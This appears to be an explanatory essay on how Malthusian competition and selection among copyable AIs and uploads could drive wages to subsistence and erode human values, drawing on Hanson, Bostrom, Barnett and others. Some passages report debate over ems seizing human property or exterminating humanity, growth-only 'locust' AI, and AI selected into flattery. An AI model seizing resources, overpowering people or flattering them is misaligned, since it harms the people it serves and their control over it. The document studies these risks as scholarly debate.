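# Malthusian Competition and the "Moloch" Framing of Futures with Many AIs

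## What is the worry that competition among AIs would destroy what people value?

One long-standing worry is that ordinary competition among advanced AIs could harm people, even without a malfunction or a war. If many AI systems working for different owners compete for customers, money and computing power, the systems that are best at getting these will win. Nothing guarantees that those systems will also preserve things people care about, such as leisure, honesty, concern for the weak or conscious experience. Keeping any of these puts a competitor at a disadvantage, so when one competitor drops it, rivals must do the same or lose ground. Many writers call the incentives behind this process "Moloch", a name that the blogger Scott Alexander took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

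In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has taken in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not that direction is bad. Assadi uses "value erosion" for cases where competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. The spread of farming is the historical precedent. On a reading of the evidence that Assadi considers plausible, farmers got more food from the same land, so they fed larger populations and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. This outcome was not anyone's decision, and nobody could have controlled it with Stone Age technology.

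### Many powers or one

In a multipolar world, several independent powers or AI systems hold comparable influence, while in a unipolar world one of them dominates. A town with four rival supermarkets is multipolar, whereas a mining town where one company owns the shops and houses and provides the jobs is unipolar.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the extreme case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. Rivalry can continue within a singleton, much as football clubs compete hard within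 a league that sets the rules and can expel clubs that break them.

Selection occurs when whatever reproduces or accumulates fastest gains a larger share, whether or not anyone intends it. If a gardener mows every week just to keep the grass short, after some years daisies and clover will have spread and the taller plants will have gone. In a race to the bottom, each party lowers a standard because its rivals do. One shop opens on Sundays to attract customers, its neighbour follows, and soon both shopkeepers work seven days a week to serve the same customers as before.

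### Two firms, three kinds of trouble

Suppose two parcel-delivery firms, Alder and Birch, share a city's market. An AI system runs each firm, setting prices, writing contracts, flying drones and deciding what to invest.

Alder and Birch both test every software update for a week before installing it. Alder then cuts testing to a day and lowers its prices. Birch loses customers and does the same. Their market shares end up the same as before, but each firm earns less per parcel and more drones crash. Both would sign a binding agreement to return to a week of testing. This is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gives the example of an arms race, in which each side builds a huge arsenal to match the other's, though both would rather keep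 small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. The solution is coordination, which is hard to achieve even though everyone involved wants it.

Now change Birch's goal. Both firms earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. Alder pays half of that to its owners, who spend it on holidays, concerts and their children, so Alder's capital grows by 5 per cent a year. Birch's AI system treats growth as an end in itself and reinvests everything, so Birch grows by 10 per cent. If the two start equal, Birch holds 91 per cent of their combined capital after fifty years and 99 per cent after a hundred. Alder has not shrunk. After fifty years it is eleven times its original size. But nearly all the wealth in the market now serves a system that spends on nothing except expansion, and Alder cannot propose a truce, because Birch has no wish to slow down. This is selection, and Carlsmith, who calls agents with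 values like Birch's "locusts", complains that writers too often confuse it with the arms-race kind of trouble. (Alder's owners could reply by saving everything now and spending it much later. Whether that reply works is a dispute of its own.)

Finally, suppose both firms claim the same warehouse site, worth £10 million. A trial would cost each firm £1 million. Alder has a document that gives it a 90% chance of winning, so after costs it can expect £8 million from a trial, and Birch can expect nothing. Splitting the value nine to one would leave each firm £1 million better off than a trial would. But Alder hides the document so that Birch cannot prepare a response. Birch thinks the odds are even, expects £4 million from a trial, and assumes Alder's demand is a bluff. They go to court and spend £2 million between them. This is bargaining failure, a costly conflict between parties who would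 both have preferred some available settlement. Private information can cause it, and so can a party's inability to make binding promises. Assadi counts both among the obstacles that future technology might ease.

The cases overlap, since one could fairly describe the testing race as a deal that Alder and Birch failed to make, but each case calls for a different remedy. A regulator that can levy fines could end the testing race. Settling the lawsuit requires a way to prove what a document contains without handing it over, or a mediator both sides trust. If Birch wants only growth, the remaining options are to stop such firms from arising or to limit their size, and that takes someone with power over both firms. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control over competition, and also finds the prospect scary.

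### Malthus's argument and the escape from it

Much of the case for worrying about selection among AIs comes from an argument over two centuries old. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus held that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, as the population of the United States was then doing, while food production can at best rise by a fixed amount in each such period. In his example, Britain starts with seven million people and enough food for all of them, and every twenty-five years it produces enough additional food for another seven million. After a century of doubling, it would have 112 million people and enough food for 35 million.

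A country cannot feed 112 million people with food for 35 million, so something must limit its population. Malthus described how this would happen through wages. As the number of workers grows, more of them compete for the same jobs, so wages fall while food prices rise. Raising a family becomes harder, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to clear and fertilise more land until the food supply catches up with the population. Living conditions improve, and the cycle repeats.

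In a Malthusian trap, population grows as fast as resources allow and average income stays near subsistence. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of the economic historian Gregory Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms*, derives this result from three assumptions. Birth rates rise with living standards, death rates fall with them, and living standards fall as population grows, because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Together, these assumptions imply a single level of income at which births equal deaths. When income is above that level, the population grows and income falls; when income is below it, the population shrinks and income recovers. A better plough therefore makes people richer only until the population has grown enough to absorb the gain.

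Subsistence in this sense is the income at which births equal deaths. It varies from one society to another and need not mean hunger. An English farm labourer's daily wage was worth about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650, according to Clark's figures. Population was stable at both dates, and both wages were well above the two pounds a day that would have kept the labourer fit for work.

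England's history fits the Malthusian model well for several centuries. Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) reports that the Black Death cut the population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in the three years after 1348. The survivors could abandon the poorest land, and by the end of the century average income had risen by almost half. Between 1450 and 1650, total output more than doubled, but the population grew just as fast, so average income did not rise.

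This pattern ended when output began to grow consistently faster than population, since income per head grows at roughly the difference between the two rates. Historians date the change differently depending on what they measure. In Our World in Data's figures, population and income per head start to rise together around 1685. Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) find no productivity growth in England before 1600, then 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860, with rapid population growth holding wages down for much of that time. CORE Econ's textbook account, *Technology and incentives*, dates the end of the pattern to around 1800 and the sustained rise in wages to after 1830. It credits the rise in wages partly to trade unions, the extension of the vote and limits on child labour, since higher output alone does not determine how much workers receive. By 2020 average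 income in England was about £29,000 a year, some twenty-four times its level in the centuries after the Black Death.

Human incomes rose above subsistence partly because invention sped up and partly because people multiply slowly. A couple can have at most about one child a year, the child takes some fifteen years to grow up, and most couples in rich countries have chosen to have far fewer children than they could feed. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), estimated that the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year over the previous three decades, while population had grown by just over 1 per cent. He did not think this gap was secure even among humans. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, have averaged nine children per woman, and if social conditions stayed the same for many generations, groups or dispositions like theirs would spread until Malthusian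 conditions returned.

### What cheap copying would change

With minds that run on computers, it might take very little time. An upload is a working software copy of a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared making one to moving a program onto a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works. An upload needs no childhood or schooling, so a copy of a trained lawyer would have the lawyer's skills from the start, and such copies could multiply as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

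Hanson was writing about a future in which uploading arrives before human-level AI, but AI systems are already programs and need no brain scan. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, extended the point to them and suggested that a population of uploads could double in days or less. Even much slower copying would outpace economic growth. Suppose output doubles every year, far faster than any economy has ever grown, while the number of copies doubles every month. After one year there are 4,096 copies for every original but only twice the output, so output per head has fallen to about one two-thousandth of what it was. Long before then, the copies would be unable to pay for more hardware and electricity, and this shortage would limit their numbers as hunger limited human populations in Malthus's account. Settling other planets would not help for long because, as Bostrom points out,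 even expansion at the speed of light increases resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying is exponential.

Cheap copying would remove the protection that slow reproduction has given people since about 1800, and average income would fall towards the cost of keeping a copy running. This would happen only if somebody wants the copies, pays for them and is free to make them, and Bostrom's version assumes that society places no limits on reproduction. He was challenging the confidence that evolution and history will keep going well because they have gone well so far, not predicting this outcome.

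The danger comes from scarcity combined with selection. Low average income alone would not destroy what people value, as the well-fed labourers of 1400 show. People who live far above subsistence can take an afternoon off or keep to a principle that loses them money. Close to subsistence, an AI copy that spends on such things may be unable to pay for next month's computing, and a copy that spends nothing on them takes its place. Assadi warns that modern abundance may be a poor guide to the future because it could be a short interlude between two Malthusian ages.

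The idea developed among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to change the human condition, many of whom met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Hanson published his essay in the magazine *Extropy* and credited discussions on the Extropians list. Bostrom circulated a draft of his paper on evolution in 2001, with comments from Hanson among others, and later mentioned the finished version on another list, SL4 (the announcement is preserved in Michael Wilson's 2004 reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*). Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford became a center for this line of thought. In 2014, his book *Superintelligence* and Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" brought it to a much wider readership. Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Allan Dafoe took it up in 2020 in their work on AI safety and governance. By 2025, Carlsmith could point to the same worry in papers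 such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose readers sense that something frightening would remain even after engineers learned to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them.

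## Why would minds that can be copied end up earning only what it costs to run them?

Wages would fall through a series of individual decisions, each reasonable for the person making it. In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for copying an uploaded contract lawyer. She does not mind whether there are more people like her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

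Lawyers earn far more than that minimum, so nobody needs to give the copy any money. It can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still prefer existing to not existing. The original may like having a copy for company but dislike competing with it for work. These preferences affect the income at which she stops agreeing to be copied, but she and her copies keep copying themselves while wages stay above that level.

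Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a few who accept can fill every job for lawyers, because each can be copied as many times as needed. Wages therefore fall to about the lowest that any capable upload will accept. Lawyers who want more lose their work, and a large share of those still practising are copies of the same person.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Hanson gives no figures, but suppose one million human lawyers each earn $100 an hour, and clients' total spending on legal work stays fixed at $100 million an hour. One upload is willing to work for $3 an hour, most of which goes on electricity and loan repayments. At that wage, the clients' budget pays for about 33 million lawyers, a number that a single upload could reach in about 25 doublings.

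If every copy makes one more copy each month, this takes about two years, and for most of that time hardly anyone would notice. After twelve months there are 4,096 copies and the wage is still above 99 dollars. After twenty months the copies outnumber the human lawyers and the wage has halved. Five months later it is 3 dollars. Clients now get 33 times as much legal work for the same money, so society can become richer even though lawyers' wages have fallen by 97 per cent.

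The fixed budget affects only the number of copies. If clients had less use for extra legal work, there would be fewer copies, but the wage would still fall to 3 dollars, because at any higher wage another copy would earn more than it costs to run. The result does depend on nobody restricting the number of copies. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep wages high, and he expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many of them there will be. If only one family were willing to work cheaply, and it limited its numbers, it could charge 99 dollars and take every job from the humans while wages barely fell.

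Hanson expected other things to slow the fall in wages. New workers learn most of a job from their colleagues, a large family of identical minds may run short of ideas in creative work, and janitors would be safe for longer than programmers because early uploads would lack good bodies. Wages would stop falling when almost no capable upload thought more copies worth making, or when copies living on any less would be too unproductive to earn even that. Hanson doubted that reluctance to make copies would last, since the uploads willing to accept the least would multiply fastest.

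### Hanson's advice

Hanson did not mean this as a warning. An upload economy would raise the total value of land, company shares and everything else people own. A person with a share in all of it, including the firms that lend to uploads, would grow richer even as their wages fell, because loan repayments would pass much of the copies' earnings to investors. Hanson advised readers to spread their savings widely, to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets, and to save more if they could do neither.

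If voters forced politicians to act, Hanson wanted politicians to tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers rather than ban the technology. He admitted that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. But he argued that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it. The delay would make things worse, because hardware would be cheaper by then and copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every job at once.

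Hanson also considered whether uploads might seize everyone else's property. He argued that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but don't because they have tall friends and know that another group might be next. Slaves and segregated minorities have fewer such ties to the rest of society, and they rebel more often. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, borrow and lend alongside everyone else. He thought it unwise to treat them as property or to tax them especially heavily, which limits how large the tax he had just recommended could be.

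### A model of wages and growth

Later, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard growth model that covers both uploads and AI. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour by humans or by machines intelligent enough to replace them, M is ordinary computers that help workers, and K is all other capital. Computer prices halve every two years.

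At first a machine worker costs more than a human, so nobody builds one. Computers do the few jobs they are best at, which makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise along with output per person. Eventually hardware becomes so cheap that a machine worker is as good an investment as an ordinary computer. After that, investors build more machine workers whenever wages are high enough to cover the cost of the hardware, so wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Wages can fall below what a human needs to live on if a machine worker costs less than that to run.

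With parameters Hanson chose to be conservative, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before this point and by 45 per cent a year after it, doubling every eighteen months. If those rates lasted ten years, output would grow about ninetyfold and the amount of labour nearly three-thousandfold. Wages would drop to a thirty-second of their starting level, while somebody living on a fixed share of the world's capital would be about ninety times richer.

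The outcome for workers can reverse if rich owners insist on being served by real people as a mark of status. If such work keeps a fifth of labour's former weight in production, wages rise with output again and the economy still doubles every 27 months. Hanson supported the model's growth rates by extrapolating from economic history, which gave a median date of around 2025 for an economy that doubles every year or two. That date has passed without such a jump, but the model itself does not depend on the date.

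### *The Age of Em* and its critic

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads, which it calls "ems", short for emulations. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said the first consequence is that all humans lose their jobs. A passage reprinted on the economics blog Econlib puts em wages near the full cost of the hardware that runs an em's brain. Talent stops earning a premium because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one, so employers hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Hanson was forecasting what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

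Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, accepted the Malthusian core of the book but attacked much of the rest in a second post on Econlib. He objected most strongly to Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month. He argued that zoning rules alone could prevent that, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the rate of growth. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that growth had already sped up more than fiftyfold twice, with farming and then with industry, and that standard models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that faster growth runs into more obstacles at once. He put the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems existed.

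Caplan may well be right about this, but that wouldn't stop wages from falling. Wages fall when the number of copies grows faster than output, so obstacles that slow the building of houses and railways but not of computers would make the fall steeper. Only a shortage of computers would protect workers. A reader of Caplan's post asked what the ems would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces the means of subsistence, which for ems are computers, energy and cooling.

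Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about whether ems would be free. Caplan expected owners to copy the most compliant people they could find and threaten them with pain. Hanson pointed to research in which threats improve only routine physical work, and argued in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people alive today are nothing like docile robots. Caplan objected that this research covers workers who can quit, and gave the counterexample of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly. That is one case against a large literature, but he is right that the literature provides little evidence about workers who can't leave. The question matters less for wages than it seems to, because a free em would earn roughly its running costs, which is also about what an enslaved em would cost its owner.

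### AI that was never a person

Hanson's argument needs one fewer step for an ordinary AI model. Nobody has to persuade a lawyer to be copied, and the company that controls the model runs another copy whenever the work brings in more than the cost of computing. If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes the price of the work down towards that cost.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, works out what this would mean for human workers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which falls if the workforce grows and nothing else does. Suppose, with invented figures, that labour has an exponent of 0.6 in a formula like Hanson's,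 capital 0.3 and land 0.1. If AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages only halve, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. If technology then becomes twice as productive, wages return to their original level.

Barnett thinks any of these could happen in the coming decades. Computing hardware is easier to multiply than railways, but AI would also help build railways and invent things. Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because invention must eventually run out. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After that, land and energy would set the limit, as land did before 1800. In my invented figures, a thousandfold expansion only halves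 wages, which suggests that this squeeze could be slow. It would be much faster if land and energy are harder to replace than they are in the formula.

Nothing would stop wages from falling below what humans need to live. In Malthus's world, hunger shrank the workforce, which pushed wages back up, but AI copies would keep filling jobs at wages on which a human would starve. They might also bid up the price of farmland to put computers on it. Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work where their disadvantage relative to AI is smallest. Barnett agrees, but comparative advantage guarantees only that people do better by trading than by not trading, and they could still earn too little to buy enough food.

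A more basic objection is that AI is a machine, and machines have been raising wages for two hundred years. Looms and lorries replaced weavers and carters, but they needed people to run them, and cheaper goods created new industries. AI will also take over some jobs long before others, and in the meantime many people could do well by directing it. This seems right for a period in which AI can do most work but not all of it. Barnett's argument is about what happens afterwards, when AI can also do the directing and fill the new jobs. Calling AI capital does not rescue the objection at that point. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for something that does a worker's job but that investors can own and build more of, like any machine.

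The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He also assumes that computers can learn to do all work, and finds that a person's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That value need not be small, because an accountant who does the job frees computing power for other uses. Some work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, might never be worth automating, but its wages would have the same ceiling. Labour's share of total income still shrinks towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the eventual computing capacity of the economy at up to 10^54.

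Yet total wages in this model end up higher than they were before AGI. In the proof, a group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what it did before. They could earn their old wages there, so if markets are efficient, the AI economy must pay workers as a group at least as much. The argument fails if the workers also need land, energy or minerals, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because of those resources, which is the main difference between his view and Restrepo's. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, which helps people who own land.

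In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from a good deal of it. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

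### Who would be poor?

Most of the poor would be AIs. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan sums up a conversation in which he and Hanson nearly agreed as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that a growing population makes people richer. Wages fall to subsistence for everyone, but humans also own land, companies and robots, while robots have only their wages. Caplan adds that if robots feel nothing, their poverty isn't troubling.

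ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* corrected the slogan to plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which is closer to what the models show. In them, owners are protected, whoever they are. A human with no property would have to compete at the AI's wage while needing food and a home, and so could be worse off than any AI, whose wage at least covers its costs.

Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent own no shares. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, income in the United States scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public companies well over 0.9. The poorer half of the country holds about half its wealth in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an automated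 economy. If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini index for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In the past, this kind of inequality limited itself. When a rich family bought more hammers, each hammer became less valuable and each worker more valuable, so wages rose. Once robots can swing the hammers, this limit disappears, and whoever saves the most keeps getting richer relative to everyone else. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machinery for workers who produced little without it.

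Trammell and Patel conclude that almost nothing except a steep, worldwide tax on capital could contain this. The tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes in one respect, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard. But it would be harder to collect, because capital could move abroad faster. An investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home if returns are 5 per cent a year, but only a year if returns are 100 per cent. Land and other natural resources cannot move, but they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income today, so taxing them would raise too little to offset extreme inequality.

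Workers may also lose influence as savers. For now, their savings help pay for new machines, so automation that cut wages too quickly could run short of funding. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which income from machines and artificial labour generates enough saving to pay for further automation without workers' savings. In their model, this can happen even while automation is lowering total output, because automation shifts income to the people who finance it. Far-sighted investors start to rely less on workers' savings before those savings stop being useful. The remaining jobs might pay as well as before, or better, but there would be fewer of them.

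Owning capital protects people only while others respect their ownership. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson hopes that ems will leave human property alone, as workers today leave retirees' property alone, because everyone depends on the same courts and banks. Caplan replied that ems run so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had even a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing everything, the risk would be about 40 per cent a year. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every generation, although laws that have lasted for ninety generations are probably safer than new ones. Caplan himself expected ems to be too docile to try. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last a year or two. When Caplan later wrote that Hanson gave a 30 per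 cent chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year, Hanson commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant 30 per cent at most.

Barnett, who is optimistic about human welfare overall, does not rule out expropriation or violent revolution either. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but if wages were below subsistence, they could no longer survive by working.

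## What kinds of mind would such an economy select for?

Hanson expected uploads to become less reluctant to work for subsistence wages, because selection would change what they value. A copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Uploads could also multiply as fast as their world changes, whereas people have had only about a dozen generations in the last few centuries, too few for evolution to adapt them to modern life.

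Hanson argued that selection would in the long run favour lineages (an original upload and all its copies) that treat a new copy as one investment among others, to be weighed against training or rest, rather than those that copy most eagerly. Uploads who make copies just because they like having many of them become numerous at first, but later fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Uploads who are shy about copying miss profitable chances and also fall behind. The lineages that treat copying as an investment end up with the most money, which they can use to make more copies.

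Selection would therefore remove what Hanson called "frills", meaning consumption that does not raise long-term productivity enough to cover its cost. A weekend off would remain if it made the worker productive enough afterward to make up for the lost work. Hanson thought the wish for children would be the hardest value to change. Children would usually be a poor investment, however, because copies of adults could supply fresh perspectives more cheaply.

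Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy costs $1,000 to make and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. A lineage that makes a hundred copies spends $100,000 and can expect about $200,000 back, but about ninety copies run out of money and lose their hardware. An upload who sees this as ninety deaths will refuse to make the copies. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who see the loss of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

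Such minds would still be careful about risks to the whole lineage. Suppose a coin toss each year decides whether all of a lineage's wealth grows by 80 per cent or shrinks by 60 per cent. The average gain is 10 per cent a year, but one good year and one bad year together multiply wealth by 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the lineage has less than 4 per cent of its starting wealth, while a rival earning a safe 5 per cent a year has 2.7 times what it started with. In the mailing-list post *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) forecast a future of patient, risk-averse, asexual minds.

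Lenders could bring this about faster than blind evolution, which works only as unprofitable lineages fail. They would look to finance copies of the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people would be the most likely to repay. Someone might also try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and start again from the same saved state until it worked. Hanson did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

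### The economic model behind the claim

Hanson cited *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) for the general principle. The paper models an economy in which natural selection acts on preferences and population depends on resources. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. This is consistent with Hanson's point about over-eager copiers, since a lineage that outgrows its resources cannot maintain its numbers.

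The people in this model follow the "golden rule" of saving, which gives the highest level of consumption that every generation can enjoy. The best rate lies between saving nothing, which would soon leave a society without tools, and saving everything, which would leave it with nothing to eat. In a textbook economy where capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function, the best rate is 30 per cent of income. People who save at this rate act as if their descendants' consumption mattered as much as their own.

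Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that rich Western countries save well below the golden-rule rate, while some Asian countries come closer to it. He mentions risks that hit everyone at once as one possible reason. Hanson could answer that human values lag behind a fast-changing world and that copying would remove the lag. But then saving behaviour today offers little support for the model.

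### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Hanson assumed that uploads would remain mostly whole human minds, and he declined to predict much about what would happen after people learn to take minds apart. Bostrom's 2004 paper on evolution starts from that point. In its first scenario, engineers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread.

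An upload might then stop doing its own arithmetic and buy time on a specialist module when it needs to do its accounts. Next it might hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to manage its assets and make its personal decisions. Uploads that do these things themselves because they enjoy it, as some people knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that outsource.

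As background, Bostrom cites the economic literature on why companies do some work in-house and buy the rest. An arithmetic module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case the most efficient package might still be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it. Human minds may be a good design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy a skill at will or send large amounts of data to another brain.

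What replaces them could be more intricate and capable than anything alive today, but it might not be conscious. Bostrom compares it to a multinational company. Most people assume that a company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, and would feel no guilt about closing it once it served nobody. If neither the new economy nor any part of it is conscious, its wealth benefits no one. In his 2014 book he called such a world "a Disneyland with no children", a phrase that Scott Alexander took up in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.

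### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting came from dispositions that helped human ancestors reproduce, but in the future the fittest way to live might be endless repetitive work that improves some measure of output by a tiny fraction.

Constant work need not be miserable, however. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from his book, Bostrom warns readers not to project their own feelings onto an imagined worker. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of the same chapter, lists some of his reasons why such a worker might be happy: employers would probably choose people who like working, happiness may help people work harder, and a digital worker would be free of injury and some other present causes of unhappiness.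 In the discussion below the summary, Hanson added that uploads would feel no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted to, and that their virtual surroundings could look luxurious. Another participant replied that uploads who cared about luxury would lose to uploads who thought only about their jobs.

The answer depends largely on how much minds can be edited. Alexander is pretty sure that if minds could edit themselves and others, harsh competition would eliminate everything that isn't maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. Without such editing, a human mind probably needs rest and company to work well. Even then, an employer could save a copy of a worker's mind just after a holiday and start each day's work from that copy, so one holiday would serve for thousands of working days.

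Hanson also questions whether people today should judge their descendants' lives. Foragers often despised the way farmers lived, and farmers despised industrial life, so he thinks people should learn how their descendants experience their own lives before disowning them. This is good advice if those descendants take pride and pleasure in what they do, but it cannot help with the mindless outsourcers, because they have no experiences to learn about.

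### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt what he calls the Panglossian view, the confidence that evolution and history will keep going well.

Suppose life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it begins, before any thinking beings evolve. Thinking beings on the remaining planets will still look back on an unbroken history of success. They would see the same thing if success were almost guaranteed, so they cannot tell from their history which kind of universe they live in. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. It applies to the history that led up to thinking beings, and much less to the progress people have made since.

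His other argument also applies to recent progress. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the conditions that made pleasant traits useful may not last. People today are in what Bostrom calls evolutionary disequilibrium, because their desires suit an older environment. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone wants to. He cites a study of Western women in which university graduates had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Given enough time, selection would change such desires, as the example of the Hutterites suggests. People's current enjoyment of books and small families is therefore weak evidence of what selection would preserve.

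### Could play and art survive as advertising?

Disequilibrium cannot explain dancing or joking, because people were already doing both in the Pleistocene. A common explanation is that such behaviour is a costly signal. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health, and peahens prefer males that have one. Perhaps future minds will write poetry for a similar reason, to show potential partners or employers how capable they are.

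Bostrom has three replies. First, much display in nature exists to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to do because they would reproduce by copying. Second, future minds may have easier ways to prove their worth. Banks already trust ownership certificates and statements more than a designer suit, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that mind might not need to give a recital to prove its abilities. Third, a display that uses up resources need not be valuable in itself. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

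The hopeful possibility remains open, and Bostrom does not claim otherwise. His point about auditors depends on how much of a mind they can measure. If creativity or loyalty remained hard to verify, minds might still have to demonstrate these traits, perhaps in ways that people today would enjoy.

### What if people do the selecting?

Customers and developers now have the role of Hanson's lenders for AI systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this makes a large difference, because animals evolved a drive to grab resources by competing for them, whereas people keep the AI systems they find useful. The likely result is a submissive flatterer with no wish to dominate anyone. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will want to conquer humanity, but Bostrom's scenarios do not require any such wish, since the arithmetic module that uploads hire is already useful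 and obedient.

People may not always be the ones who choose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a later stage in which the traits of AI systems also depend on how well earlier systems designed and spread their successors. The paper predicts that this process will differ radically from biological evolution, so conclusions drawn from animals may not carry over.

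*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes when selection could also favour helpfulness. In its model, an AI that helps people gives up resources it could have used to make more copies of itself. If its help simply makes humanity richer, rival AIs share the benefit without giving up resources, and the helper's share of the population shrinks. But copies of one model can all fail together. If people repair the helpful systems first, helpfulness slows a lineage's growth in ordinary years but lets it survive a bad one. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour over either alone.

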